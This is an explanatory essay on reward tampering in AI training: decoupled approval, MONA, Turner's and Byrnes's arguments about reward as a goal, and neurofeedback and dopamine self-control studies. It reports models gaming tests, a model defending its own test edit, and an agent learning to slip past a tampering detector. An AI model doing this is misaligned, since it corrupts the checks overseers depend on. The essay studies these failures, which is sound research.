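Suppose an agent works or tampers with equal probability. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to any score the agent receives. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, the agent gets feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so half the scores for each action carry the extra 10. Working then scores 1 + 5 = 6 on average and tampering scores 0 + 5 = 5, which is the same difference of 1 in favour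 of working as there would be without any corruption.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for the policy gradient, the family of methods that also trains language models. If d is the true approval of the queried action q and c is the corruption, the expected update is

E[(d + c) ∇ log π(q)] = E[d ∇ log π(q)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(q)]

Here π(q) is the policy's probability of choosing the query q, and ∇ log π(q) is the direction to change the policy's parameters to make q more likely. The corruption is a separate factor because it depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of q. Making some queries more likely makes others less likely, so the average of ∇ log π(q) over the policy's own choices is always zero. The last term is therefore zero. The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to every possible query.

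The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback an agent receives, so the agent can falsify it by pushing a block. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Q-learning, in the table, is a method that learns to estimate each action's worth.

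| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, not passed through the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

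Tampering drops most with the change from ordinary reward to approval, before any decoupling. The approval agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by about half in one case and two-thirds in the other. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably close to the rate of accidental disturbance.

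The detector row supports the worry about barriers. The detector worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval with a policy gradient earned about 7% less return than the agent in the last row, which is in effect the isolated agent. That agent earned the highest return and matched the lowest tampering rate. The approval scores came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, so the experiment shows how to use an accurate overseer whose messages the agent can corrupt, but not how to obtain one. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could judge one by one.

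### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

The second design, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), targets reward hacks that take several steps, where an early step earns little and only sets up a later one (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the reward that follows. MONA credits it with its own reward plus the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the action will help, made without seeing what happened next.

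One test is a gridworld with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The user wants one block in the hole, and the camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, the episode continues and the agent can score with both blocks. This is tampering with the inputs, since the camera no longer shows what is happening.

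If the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 25, the first earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the second earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so an agent trained on the total learns to block the camera. The blocking move itself earns −0.01. MONA gives that move no credit for the later reward, and an overseer who has never thought of the trick has no reason to approve of pushing a block there. Farquhar and colleagues found that the MONA agent did not block the camera, while agents that optimised over longer horizons did.

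In this test, the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. When the researchers added noise to it to imitate a less competent overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. The researchers could find that horizon because they could see what the agent was doing, but a developer who saw only the reward might mistake the start of hacking for an improvement.

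The MONA paper also describes two experiments with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training produced tests so simple that almost any code would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

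The other experiment shows how easily the protection can be lost. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more harshly for some nationalities, so the rewritten text still signalled which decision to make. MONA prevented this, but the hidden signal came back when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model went on to make. Approval has to depend on whether an action looks sensible beforehand, not on its outcome.

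That requirement limits what an agent can learn. AlphaGo's "Move 37", in a 2016 Go match, looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it. In early 2025 they considered the method probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

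### What today's agentic training lacks

Language-model agents learn mostly from outcomes, which MONA rules out. In Ivison and colleagues' recipe, a command that weakens the tests at step 5 is reinforced when the tests pass at step 60. Each task gets 32 attempts of up to 64 tool calls, so MONA would need up to 2,048 judgements per task, while the recipe needs 32 test runs. Each judgement would also have to be good enough to replace the information from the tests.

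Current-reward-function optimisation assumes an agent that predicts future states and scores them with the present rule. A policy gradient instead makes actions more or less likely after they have been scored, whichever rule produced the score. Everitt and colleagues expected agents that learn without a predictive model to be harder to convert to current-reward-function optimisation. The nearest equivalent is for the trainer to score the finished files with an untouched copy of the original tests, so that editing the tests gains the model nothing. This works only if the model can't reach the copy, so for this kind of training, removing the incentive to change the rule requires the same engineering as isolation.

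Decoupled approval requires feedback on a command that the model proposed but did not run, which a test suite can't provide. Another language model could judge the command, but the proof would not cover every way of influencing that judge. Uesato and colleagues warn of "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback specifically on queries about themselves. A persuasive comment inside a command could do this, and models already write such comments, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did to defend its edit to a test.

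The size of a step also matters, because MONA gives no protection when a whole hack fits into one step, unless the overseer notices it. One shell command can edit a test file, run the tests and delete the evidence. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from their coding experiment, in which the model could pass by hard-coding the expected outputs in its second step. They advise making steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, but smaller steps require still more judgements.

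Neither design controls what a model learns in the rest of its training. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model may still carry out such hacks if it has acquired a character that inclines it to do so.

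## The case that reward shapes a learner without becoming its goal

The argument for removing incentives assumes that a capable learner trained by reward will come to pursue reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If those computations dealt with litter and bins, the learner develops habits about litter and bins, and may never develop a goal involving reward.

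In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, and each press makes the robot more likely to repeat the decisions that came before it. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press the button again. He sees no reason for the robot to want this, since training has never reinforced a decision it made for the sake of the button.

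He uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. An agent can earn a lot of reward without being a reward optimizer.

### Why an untried action gets no reinforcement

Turner's claim is about policy gradient methods. In a simplified version, the policy keeps a number for each action, its preference, and turns the preferences into probabilities. After a group of attempts, the preference for tampering changes in proportion to

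Σ Aᵢ·Tᵢ − π(tamper) · Σ Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the reward for attempt i minus the group average, Tᵢ is 1 if that attempt tampered and 0 otherwise, and π(tamper) is the current probability of tampering. The second sum is always zero because differences from an average cancel out. If no attempt tampered, the first sum is also zero, and the preference for tampering does not change.

Suppose 16 of 32 attempts solve the task honestly and 16 fail. The average reward is 0.5, so the preference for the honest method rises by 16 × 0.5 = 8 times the learning rate, and the preference for the failing method falls by the same amount. The preference for tampering does not change. In the earlier case, with one tampered pass and 31 failures, the preference for tampering rises by 0.97 times the learning rate.

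Whether training teaches tampering therefore depends on whether the learner ever tries it. A run of 1,000 tasks with 32 attempts each gives it 32,000 chances. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of tampering, the probability that the run includes at least one case is 96%. At 1 in 100,000 the probability is 27%, and at 1 in a million it is 3%. A run ten times as long raises the 27% to 96%, so the rarity of tampering gives little protection in a large training run.

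A real language model uses the same weights for all its behaviour, rather than a separate number for each action, so training on one action can change another. A model rewarded for correcting an outdated test, where the task called for this, might become more willing to edit tests in general, even if it had never tampered with one. The arithmetic rules out direct reinforcement of tampering in that case, but not this kind of spillover.

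Textbook theorems show that some algorithms end with the policy that earns the most reward possible, which seems to contradict Turner. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of every state and passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and staying at home earns 10 at every step, which is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. A drug 20 steps away that gives a reward of 1,000 is worth 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122, so the best policy is to travel to it. Turner replies that such proofs require the algorithm to account for every state and action. An agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so no practical agent explores that way.

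### Knowing that something is rewarding

Turner's claim leaves out agents that, like people, plan with a model of the world, but Byrnes reaches a related conclusion about them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes two kinds of learning that run side by side in the brain. One updates beliefs, and the other updates desires when reward arrives. Somebody who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but still wants the same things.

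Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels more or less neutral about taking it. Reading about the drug delivers no reward, so if his learned value for taking it starts at 0, it stays at 0. If he took it and the reward was 10, the prediction error would be 10 − 0 = 10, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the value would rise to 2. He would then feel some pull the next time he thought of taking it.

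The agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* works in the same way. It predicts what a plan will lead to and rates the plan by its learned desires. It can't use the real reward function to score a plan it has not carried out. Like Everitt and colleagues' current-rule agent, it judges the future by its present standards, but experience keeps changing its standards.

Present desires can also lead an agent to avoid a reward on purpose. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Turner expects something similar of his robot. If it wants the room tidy and understands that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of tidying, it has a reason not to press. But an agent with bad desires may use the same foresight to avoid experiences that would correct them, much as the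 agent in the grid walked around its user.

### When a wish for reward does arise

Byrnes thinks an agent can come to want reward itself if it has a concept of reward and learning gives that concept credit for something good. He distinguishes a weak wish, for more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, in which the agent cares about nothing else. If wanting reward roughly corresponds to wanting to feel good, he thinks almost everyone has the weak form and almost no one has the strong form. Learning also gives credit to food and friendship, so reward is only one of several things a person wants.

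How much credit the concept gets depends partly on timing. Learning tends to credit whatever was in mind just before an unexpected reward, and people are usually thinking about the food or the friend at that moment. Credit also depends on what the agent learned first. Suppose a child's idea of eating candy already predicts the full reward of 1, and years later the child learns that candy produces certain signals in the brain. The candy still brings a reward of 1, so the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the idea of brain signals earns no credit. Byrnes calls this rule "finders keepers". He also suspects, with less confidence, that the brain favours simple sensory explanations of reward over abstract ones.

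Byrnes leaves open whether a robot whose owner controls it with a reward button would want to seize the button, and he is less reassuring than Turner about what happens over time. In *Perils* he argues that continued learning makes an agent's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. He counts wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward directly, as a special case of this. Stopping the learning early would limit the problem, but could leave the agent with crude desires that fit new situations badly. In his *Self-dialogue*, the pessimist expects an advanced agent to end up either wanting reward itself or wanting to force people to give it.

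### Why training is the decisive period

On this view, a developer has to keep the reward machinery out of reach while the learner's habits are forming. If the developer blocks access only after the learner has used it to earn reward, the learner keeps the habit it formed. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do, and compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

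Discovering how to tamper with reward matters most early in training. The learner then has few settled desires that could count against tampering. It also fails at most tasks, so a pass obtained by tampering stands out from the other attempts and gets reinforced. Later, when all 32 attempts at a task pass, 31 honestly and one by tampering, training reinforces none of them. "Early" here means before the learner can do the task in front of it. Saving the hardest tasks for the end of training therefore brings the danger back, with a model that has become better at finding ways to tamper.

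However, discovering an exploit may not be enough to teach a model a general habit of hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to learn to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to the next. Supervised training on examples produced a more general habit in GPT-OSS, another family of models. The number of available exploits is therefore a poor guide to how much tampering training will produce.

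The decisive period also ends only if learning ends. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent with a training cut-off only acts after deployment, whereas a continual learner, such as a person, acts and learns at the same time. If a model keeps learning from its users, a route to the reward machinery that opens in its third year of service is as dangerous as one that was open in training, at least on tasks the model still can't do.

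### Learning about reward from text

Turner originally doubted that a learner would think about reward early enough for training to reinforce the thought. He asked why a robot in a blue room would start out thinking about reward any more than about blue walls. In 2025 he withdrew this argument for language models, because they learn about reward and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. If a model reasons about how to get a high score while solving a coding task, training can reinforce that reasoning along with the code. Turner adds that a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and come to act it out.

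The concession removes one barrier but doesn't settle which thoughts will dominate, because the same model also reasons about the code. Researchers could test how much the reading matters by removing text about AI and reinforcement learning from one model's pretraining data, then comparing it with an ordinary model after both receive the same reinforcement learning.

### Planning a route nobody has tried

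A planning agent can find a way to tamper with its score without hitting on it by chance. It can read the scoring script, work out that a different number in the score file would count as a pass, and write that number on its first attempt. Language models write out this kind of reasoning before they act, so they can plan even when trained with a policy gradient. The earlier figure of 1 in a million may be far too low for them.

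Byrnes replies that a learner can know how to get a reward without wanting it. That reply works for cocaine but less well for coding, where a model that has learned to want passing tests may edit a test to make it pass, without caring about reward at all. A learner may therefore tamper with the reward machinery even if reward is not its goal, as long as tampering helps it get something else it wants. If reward is the goal, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023), the agent will plausibly try to seize control of the reward process whenever doing so would bring more reward.

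The dispute about what planners value is partly conceptual, because it depends on whether an agent's learned values count as estimates of reward or as aims of their own. Experiments can test whether a model uses a route after somebody describes it.

### Training across many tasks

An agent trained on a single task can do well with habits that suit that task, but modern language models train on many tasks. If there were 100 kinds of task in equal numbers, a habit that helps with only one kind would be useful in 1% of attempts, while the general aim of scoring well would be relevant in all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary reasoning. *Physics of RL*, which sets out a toy model of such training, says this advantage depends on updates carrying over between environments. It adds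 that explicit reasoning about reward could help a model explore, so that this way of thinking improves faster than its rivals even if it starts out ineffective.

Turner grants that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward, but denies that selecting for reward must produce an agent that wants it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their aim. The comparison with evolution refutes the claim that reward must become the learner's aim, but it can't show which of the aims that fit the training a learner will adopt.

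The argument from simplicity supports more than one candidate goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) notes that an AI might seek reinforcement for each action instead of reward for the whole episode. Researchers can test part of the objection by training copies of a model on 1, 10 and 100 kinds of task, then testing each copy in situations where raising the score conflicts with doing the task.

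Some evidence favours the objectors. Alex Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026) conclude that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack because doing so increases their score. Turner's evidence comes from a training sequence that Anthropic designed to lead a model towards editing its reward function. After this training, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The two findings are compatible, because a model can pursue a high score and still rarely edit the code that computes its reward.

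Whether a model counts as reward-seeking depends heavily on the definition. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* calls a motivation reward-seeking if it favours actions that the model believes will lead to high reward, even if the model has no coherent long-term goal. Turner's standard is much stricter. To change his mind, he wants a published case in which ordinary reinforcement learning produces a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself and chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied settings. A model that did so 30% of the time would not refute his prediction, but developers who had to trust its scores still couldn't use it.

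### A route that exists but has not been used

Suppose a coding agent could have overwritten its score file during training but never did. Supporters of isolation would block access to the file anyway. Those who would remove the incentive to overwrite it expect a capable agent to do so once it understands that this raises its reward. Turner and Byrnes expect the agent to carry on with the task even then, unless overwriting the file serves something it already values. They expect that to change after the first time an overwrite is rewarded.

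An experiment could separate the last two forecasts by giving one copy of the agent an accurate description of the route and letting another copy use the route and earn reward during further training. If the first copy tampers more as soon as it reads the description, reward or something close to it was already a goal. If only the second copy tampers more, the agent had to be rewarded for tampering before it formed the habit. The route should raise the score sent to the trainer while the test report still shows failures. Otherwise, an agent that only wants its tests to pass would use the route too, and the result would be weak evidence about whether it wants reward.

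## How far people and animals can control their reward circuitry by thought

People can try to control their own reward circuitry by thinking. If that circuitry is well isolated from thought, these attempts should have only weak, brief effects. Researchers have tested this by showing people the activity of their own dopamine regions and asking them to raise it, and by giving mice sugar water when they raised their own dopamine.

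### Wiring from the cortex to dopamine neurons

The prefrontal cortex, which people use to plan and to hold things in mind, sends fibres to the midbrain, giving thought a physical route to the dopamine system. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) cites animal studies in which some of these fibres connect directly to dopamine neurons and excite them, while others act through nearby cells that inhibit the dopamine neurons. Prefrontal activity may therefore lower dopamine firing as well as raise it.

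The cortex is only one of many influences on these neurons. The tracing studies in mice described earlier found dense input from the ventral striatum, and the brainstem supplies more. *Sense of agency and addiction* (2026) describes two of the brainstem routes. After an unexpected reward, neurons in the prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex excite a relay in the brainstem, which makes dopamine neurons in the VTA fire in bursts. When an expected reward fails to appear, other neurons excite the lateral habenula, which suppresses the same dopamine neurons through a second relay.

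The reward circuitry is therefore only partly insulated from thought. The higher brain influences both breathing and heartbeat, but people can pause only their breathing at will. Only experiments can show whether deliberate control of the dopamine system is more like control of breathing or of heartbeat.

### Why imagined food may not pay

Even if a thought can raise dopamine, the prediction error gives a reason why this might not work as a reward. Suppose a person at a desk expects no food, so the state they are in has a value of 0. They imagine a meal, and their expectation of reward rises to 0.6. If the discount factor γ is 1, the prediction error as the thought arrives is

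δ = 0 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.6

The thought then ends, no meal has come, and the person is back in a state worth 0:

δ = 0 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.6

The two errors cancel. Letting the fantasy fade slowly makes no difference, because an expectation that falls from 0.6 to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0 produces three errors of −0.2. If γ is 0.9, the first error is only 0.54, so the daydream ends with a small loss of 0.06. (The loss disappears if the second error is also discounted for coming one step later.)

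Repeatedly imagining a meal that doesn't arrive lowers the imagined meal's value. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value falls from 0.6 to 0.48 after the first daydream, so the next one produces a smaller rise. After ten daydreams the value is about 0.06, unless real meals have restored it.

This result assumes that the brain treats the imagined meal as a sign that food is coming. If the brain marks the meal as imaginary, there may be no rise or fall. The result also assumes that the thought doesn't lead to a real meal. If someone thinks about dinner and then cooks it, they get a real reward, so the earlier rise in expectation was correct.

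Imagining must also bring no reward of its own. Byrnes's explanation of the salt-starved rats casts some doubt on this, because in it the steering subsystem responds positively to the mere expectation of salt. If imagining a meal brought a reward of 0.3, the first error would be 0.9 and the second still −0.6, for a net gain of 0.3.

The calculation also assumes that the brain registers disappointments as fully as pleasant surprises. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing has little room to fall. If only half of the −0.6 registered, the person would have a net gain of 0.3. The two errors may also affect different habits. The rise comes just after the decision to start imagining, and the fall comes as the daydream ends, so learning could make the person more likely to start and less likely to stop, at least until the imagined meal had lost its value. The calculation makes it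 plausible that imagination is a poor source of reward, but confirming this would require measurements.

### Training people with a live display

In neurofeedback, a person watches a live measure of activity in part of their brain and tries to change it. For deep regions such as the VTA, the measure comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by several seconds. fMRI can show that the midbrain became more active, but it doesn't measure dopamine.

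Sulzer and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2013, with 31 men. The men imagined something rewarding, such as good food, an achievement, time with friends or a romantic scene, when they saw the words "Happy Time!", and did something neutral, such as mental arithmetic, when they saw "Rest". A smiley face moved up and down with the activity of the VTA and a neighbouring region, the substantia nigra. For about half the men, the display was inverted, so the face sank as activity rose. The men with the accurate display learned to raise the signal while they could see the face.

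A skill that works only with a scanner and a display would give people little control in ordinary life. Hellrung and colleagues therefore looked at transfer, which is what people can do after the feedback ends. They combined the 2013 data with data from 28 healthy volunteers in a later experiment, and gave each of the 59 people a transfer score:

(imagining − rest, after training) − (imagining − rest, before training)

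The score measured how much more imagining rewards raised a person's midbrain signal after training than before, so a rise of 0.2 before and 0.5 after would score 0.3. The two groups with accurate feedback averaged 0.01 and −0.02, and the group with the inverted display averaged −0.05. The differences were not significant, and on average the training did not measurably improve people's ability to raise the signal.

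A score of zero means only that practice with the display did not increase the effect of imagining rewards. Imagining rewards may still have an effect, since some of the same researchers had already found that it activates the midbrain in people with no neurofeedback training.

The average was close to zero, but some people improved and others got worse. Part of this variation is probably noise, but Hellrung and colleagues found signs of a real difference in ability. Among the 42 people with accurate feedback, those whose signal rose more from the first training run to the second tended to have higher transfer scores, with a correlation of 0.62. Fatigue or scanner drift should have produced a similar correlation in the 17 people with inverted feedback, but theirs was −0.3 and not significant.

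Activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex also increased more in the better regulators, and one of these areas was more closely linked to the midbrain. This fits the anatomy, although correlations can't show that the prefrontal cortex was driving the midbrain.

MacInnes and colleagues reported a more positive result in 2016. They trained people with feedback from the VTA alone and found higher average VTA activity across the group after the feedback ended. One of their comparison groups received false feedback. They also suggested different mental strategies from those in the Zurich study, which Hellrung and colleagues think may partly explain why the results differ. An experiment could test this explanation by giving one group MacInnes's instructions and another the Zurich instructions.

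In everyday life, people might leave their reward circuitry alone because they can't control it or because they don't want to. These volunteers were trying to raise the signal, as instructed, with suggestions for how to do it and a display of their progress, but most gained little that lasted. Lack of desire therefore doesn't explain their difficulties well, though lack of practice might, since Sulzer's volunteers had three training runs and those in the later experiment had two.

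### When the display is itself a reward

When neurofeedback targets the reward system, the display may itself produce some of the activity it is supposed to measure, because people find it rewarding to succeed in making the display's smiley face rise.

An experiment with a different target shows how large this effect could be. Jardim Pereira, Sayal and colleagues (2023), in *Neurofeedback-dependent influence of the ventral striatum using a working memory paradigm*, asked people to raise activity in the prefrontal cortex by silently reciting strings of digits backwards. Seventeen people saw a thermometer that tracked this activity. For ten others, the thermometer tracked signals from white matter, the brain's wiring, which they had no practical way to control. Activity in the nucleus accumbens rose in the first group and mostly fell in the second, although neither group was imagining anything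 rewarding. The second group also noticed that the thermometer did not respond to their efforts, so frustration may have contributed to the difference. Skottnik, Sorger and colleagues (2019), in *Success and failure of controlling the real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback*, likewise link success and failure at neurofeedback to the striatum.

Hellrung and colleagues think people learn neurofeedback through ordinary reinforcement, with the display as the reward. At first, people can't predict which thought will move the face on the display, so a good result is surprising and makes them more likely to repeat the thought. As they learn, the results become predictable and the prediction errors shrink. To test this, the researchers used moment-to-moment changes in the midbrain signal as a rough measure of prediction error. In the better regulators, prefrontal activity followed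 these changes less closely late in training than early on, as the theory predicts. If they are right, the training teaches people to use their reward circuitry to earn an outside reward rather than to reward themselves.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Some newer trials use neurofeedback as a treatment. In *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults*, Gu, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained people at raised risk of internet gaming disorder to lower VTA activity rather than raise it. With the feedback display on, participants lowered it more than a group given sham feedback did (P = 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 2 of 100 trials). After the feedback ended, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06). Craving fell in both groups, so the trial gives no good reason to attribute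 the drop to control of the VTA.

Cocaine users have had similar training. *Co-Boost*, the protocol for a trial that combines neurofeedback with ketamine, describes a pilot study in which regular users learned to regulate the midbrain about as well as healthy people while they had feedback, but a single session did not enable them to do it without feedback. Those who could activate the VTA more by imagining rewards unrelated to drugs had less craving and had used less cocaine over their lives. Heavy use may have weakened this ability, or people with a weaker response to ordinary rewards may be more likely to use cocaine heavily.

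The trial that drew the most attention, published by Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026, tested whether control of the reward system can strengthen the response to a vaccine. Of the 85 participants, 34 learned to raise activity in the reward system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Positive thinking might boost your immune system's responses to vaccines*. Another 34 received control neurofeedback and 17 received none, according to National Elf Service's *Can positive expectations tune the immune system?* Participants chose their own mental strategies, and those in training received a hepatitis B vaccination immediately after their last session.

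Antibody levels rose more in people whose VTA had been more active. Talma Hendler, one of the researchers, said the trial showed an effect of learning to recruit the reward system "in what seems to be a causal manner". But Nature Asia notes that the increase in antibodies did not differ significantly between the neurofeedback groups. This weakens the causal claim considerably, because only the training was randomly assigned. People whose VTA became more active might have been healthier, calmer or better rested, and any of these could affect the immune response.

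The trial was large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.3, according to the National Elf Service. At that size, VTA activity would account for about 9% of the variation in antibody response (0.3² = 0.09). The trial might still have missed a small difference between groups of 34. Training could therefore have a modest effect on immunity, but the trial doesn't establish one.

### Measuring dopamine in people

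Positron emission tomography (PET) comes closer to measuring dopamine itself. Researchers inject a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine released by the brain displaces some of the tracer from these receptors, and the scanner detects the change.

Ros, Kwiek and colleagues (2021), in *PET Imaging of Dopamine Neurotransmission During EEG Neurofeedback*, used this method with 32 healthy people. Each spent 45 minutes playing a game in which a spaceship moved forward when they met a target. Sixteen had to reduce their alpha waves, a brain rhythm detectable with electrodes on the scalp, and the other 16 had to relax a jaw muscle. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that both groups succeeded about equally often.

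Dopamine release increased in the frontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps people learn from the outcomes of their actions, but not in the thalamus, the third region measured. The increases were about the same in both groups, although only the first had reduced its alpha waves. Ros and colleagues suggest that the game's wins and losses may have triggered the release, and they cite earlier work that found dopamine release in people playing an ordinary video game.

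The participants were not trying to raise their dopamine, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could do it deliberately. The timing of the scan also made it impossible to measure dopamine release in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens and receives much of the reward signal. A better test would have people imagine rewards with no game or score, and would measure dopamine release in the striatum.

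### Mice that earned sugar with dopamine

A stronger demonstration of control comes from mice. In *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward* (2021), Foo, Lozada and colleagues implanted cells in the cortex whose fluorescence changes when dopamine is present, and watched them with a microscope through thinned bone. In untrained mice, dopamine rose in impulses about once every 140 seconds, without any obvious trigger.

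The researchers then made sugar water depend on the mouse's dopamine level. A computer checked the level every quarter of a second and released a drop whenever it passed a threshold. Each drop raised the threshold a little, so the mouse had to produce more and more dopamine to keep earning sugar water. The threshold fell again if the mouse earned nothing for a while. The researchers gave no light or tone as feedback. Nine mice each had one session a day, lasting about an hour.

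| Day | Sugar for raising dopamine? | Background dopamine level | Start of dopamine impulses, compared with licking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Flat | 11.0 seconds after |
| 2 | Yes | No significant change | 0.6 seconds after |
| 3 | Yes | Rose | 5.1 seconds before |
| 4 | No | No significant change | 22.8 seconds after |

(The averages for days 2 and 3 each leave out one outlier.)

By the second session with sugar, the impulses were also larger and more frequent, and lasted 43 seconds on average instead of 12. When the sugar stopped, the increase in the background level disappeared within a day. Foo and colleagues again rewarded three of the mice with sugar for dopamine the following day, and the increase came back, then disappeared when they withdrew the sugar a second time.

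Sugar can raise dopamine by itself, so a mouse that happened to earn one drop might have produced enough dopamine to earn the next. To test this, the researchers gave three other mice drops at random times, about once a minute. In these mice, background dopamine did not rise, and dopamine impulses did not become larger or more frequent. This supports the claim that the trained mice learned something, but the comparison group was small.

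It is also unclear what the trained mice learned to do. Foo and colleagues describe the control as volitional and infer that mice can sense their own cortical dopamine. The mice could instead have learned to tense a muscle, change their breathing or become more alert, with dopamine rising as a side effect. Neither running nor licking explained the dopamine changes well, but the researchers did not track every movement. The claim that the mice controlled their dopamine is fairly well supported, but the claim that they did so by thought is an interpretation.

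### Why access is not self-reward

In this experiment, mice raised their dopamine to earn sugar, much as they might press a lever. A machine detected the rise, and the mouse received the sugar, which supplied the reward r in the prediction-error formula. The mice had gained access to part of their dopamine system and used it to get something outside the brain.

The mice did not keep producing the dopamine after the sugar stopped, which suggests that it was not rewarding enough by itself. Rats, by contrast, press a lever for electrical stimulation even when no food follows. Untrained mice had dopamine impulses every two or three minutes, and their background level stayed flat during the first session. If each impulse had strengthened whatever thought or movement came before it, the mice might have learned to produce more without sugar, although a single session is a short test.

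Foo and colleagues measured dopamine in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, and dopamine there is also only a fraction of the brain's dopamine signal. The VTA neurons that supply this region do not extend to the striatum, so a mouse could raise dopamine in the cortex without changing it in the striatum. The impulses lasted seconds or minutes, whereas the bursts linked to prediction errors are brief. Foo and colleagues say that the impulses in untrained mice do not seem to reflect prediction errors, since nothing in the apparatus signalled a reward. They conjecture that such impulses act as false signals of coming reward, which send an animal out to search for food when it has no other reason to.

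The experiment therefore weakens the idea that mice have no control over their dopamine, but it doesn't show that they can use it to reward themselves. Repeating it with the sensor in the nucleus accumbens would be more informative. If mice could earn sugar by releasing dopamine there, and kept releasing it for weeks after the sugar stopped, that would be much stronger evidence that they can reward themselves.

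### A meditator's reward system

The most direct claim that a person can control their reward circuitry by thought concerns jhana, a form of Buddhist meditation in which practitioners concentrate until they enter states of intense joy. In 2013 Michael Hagerty and colleagues published brain recordings from one highly experienced meditator. They reported activity in the nucleus accumbens during these states and concluded that he was stimulating his own reward system by mental means alone.

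One subject can show that something is possible if the measurement is sound, but not how common it is or what caused it. Deep meditation changes breathing, which affects the blood-oxygen signal that fMRI measures. The activity could also be a result of the joy rather than its cause, and fMRI can't show whether it involved dopamine. Comparing several experienced meditators with people who breathed in the same way but did not enter jhana would remove some of these doubts.

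Ros and colleagues cite a 2002 PET study that gives more direct evidence about dopamine. It found dopamine release in the striatum, which their own scan could not cover, during a different meditation session. Together with the 2013 case, this finding makes it more likely that some people can bring about reward-related activity without food, drugs or a game. But neither study tested whether the activity made people more likely to repeat whatever had produced it. Experienced meditators do return to their practice for years, but they may do so for calm, belief or company.

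### An experiment on self-produced reward

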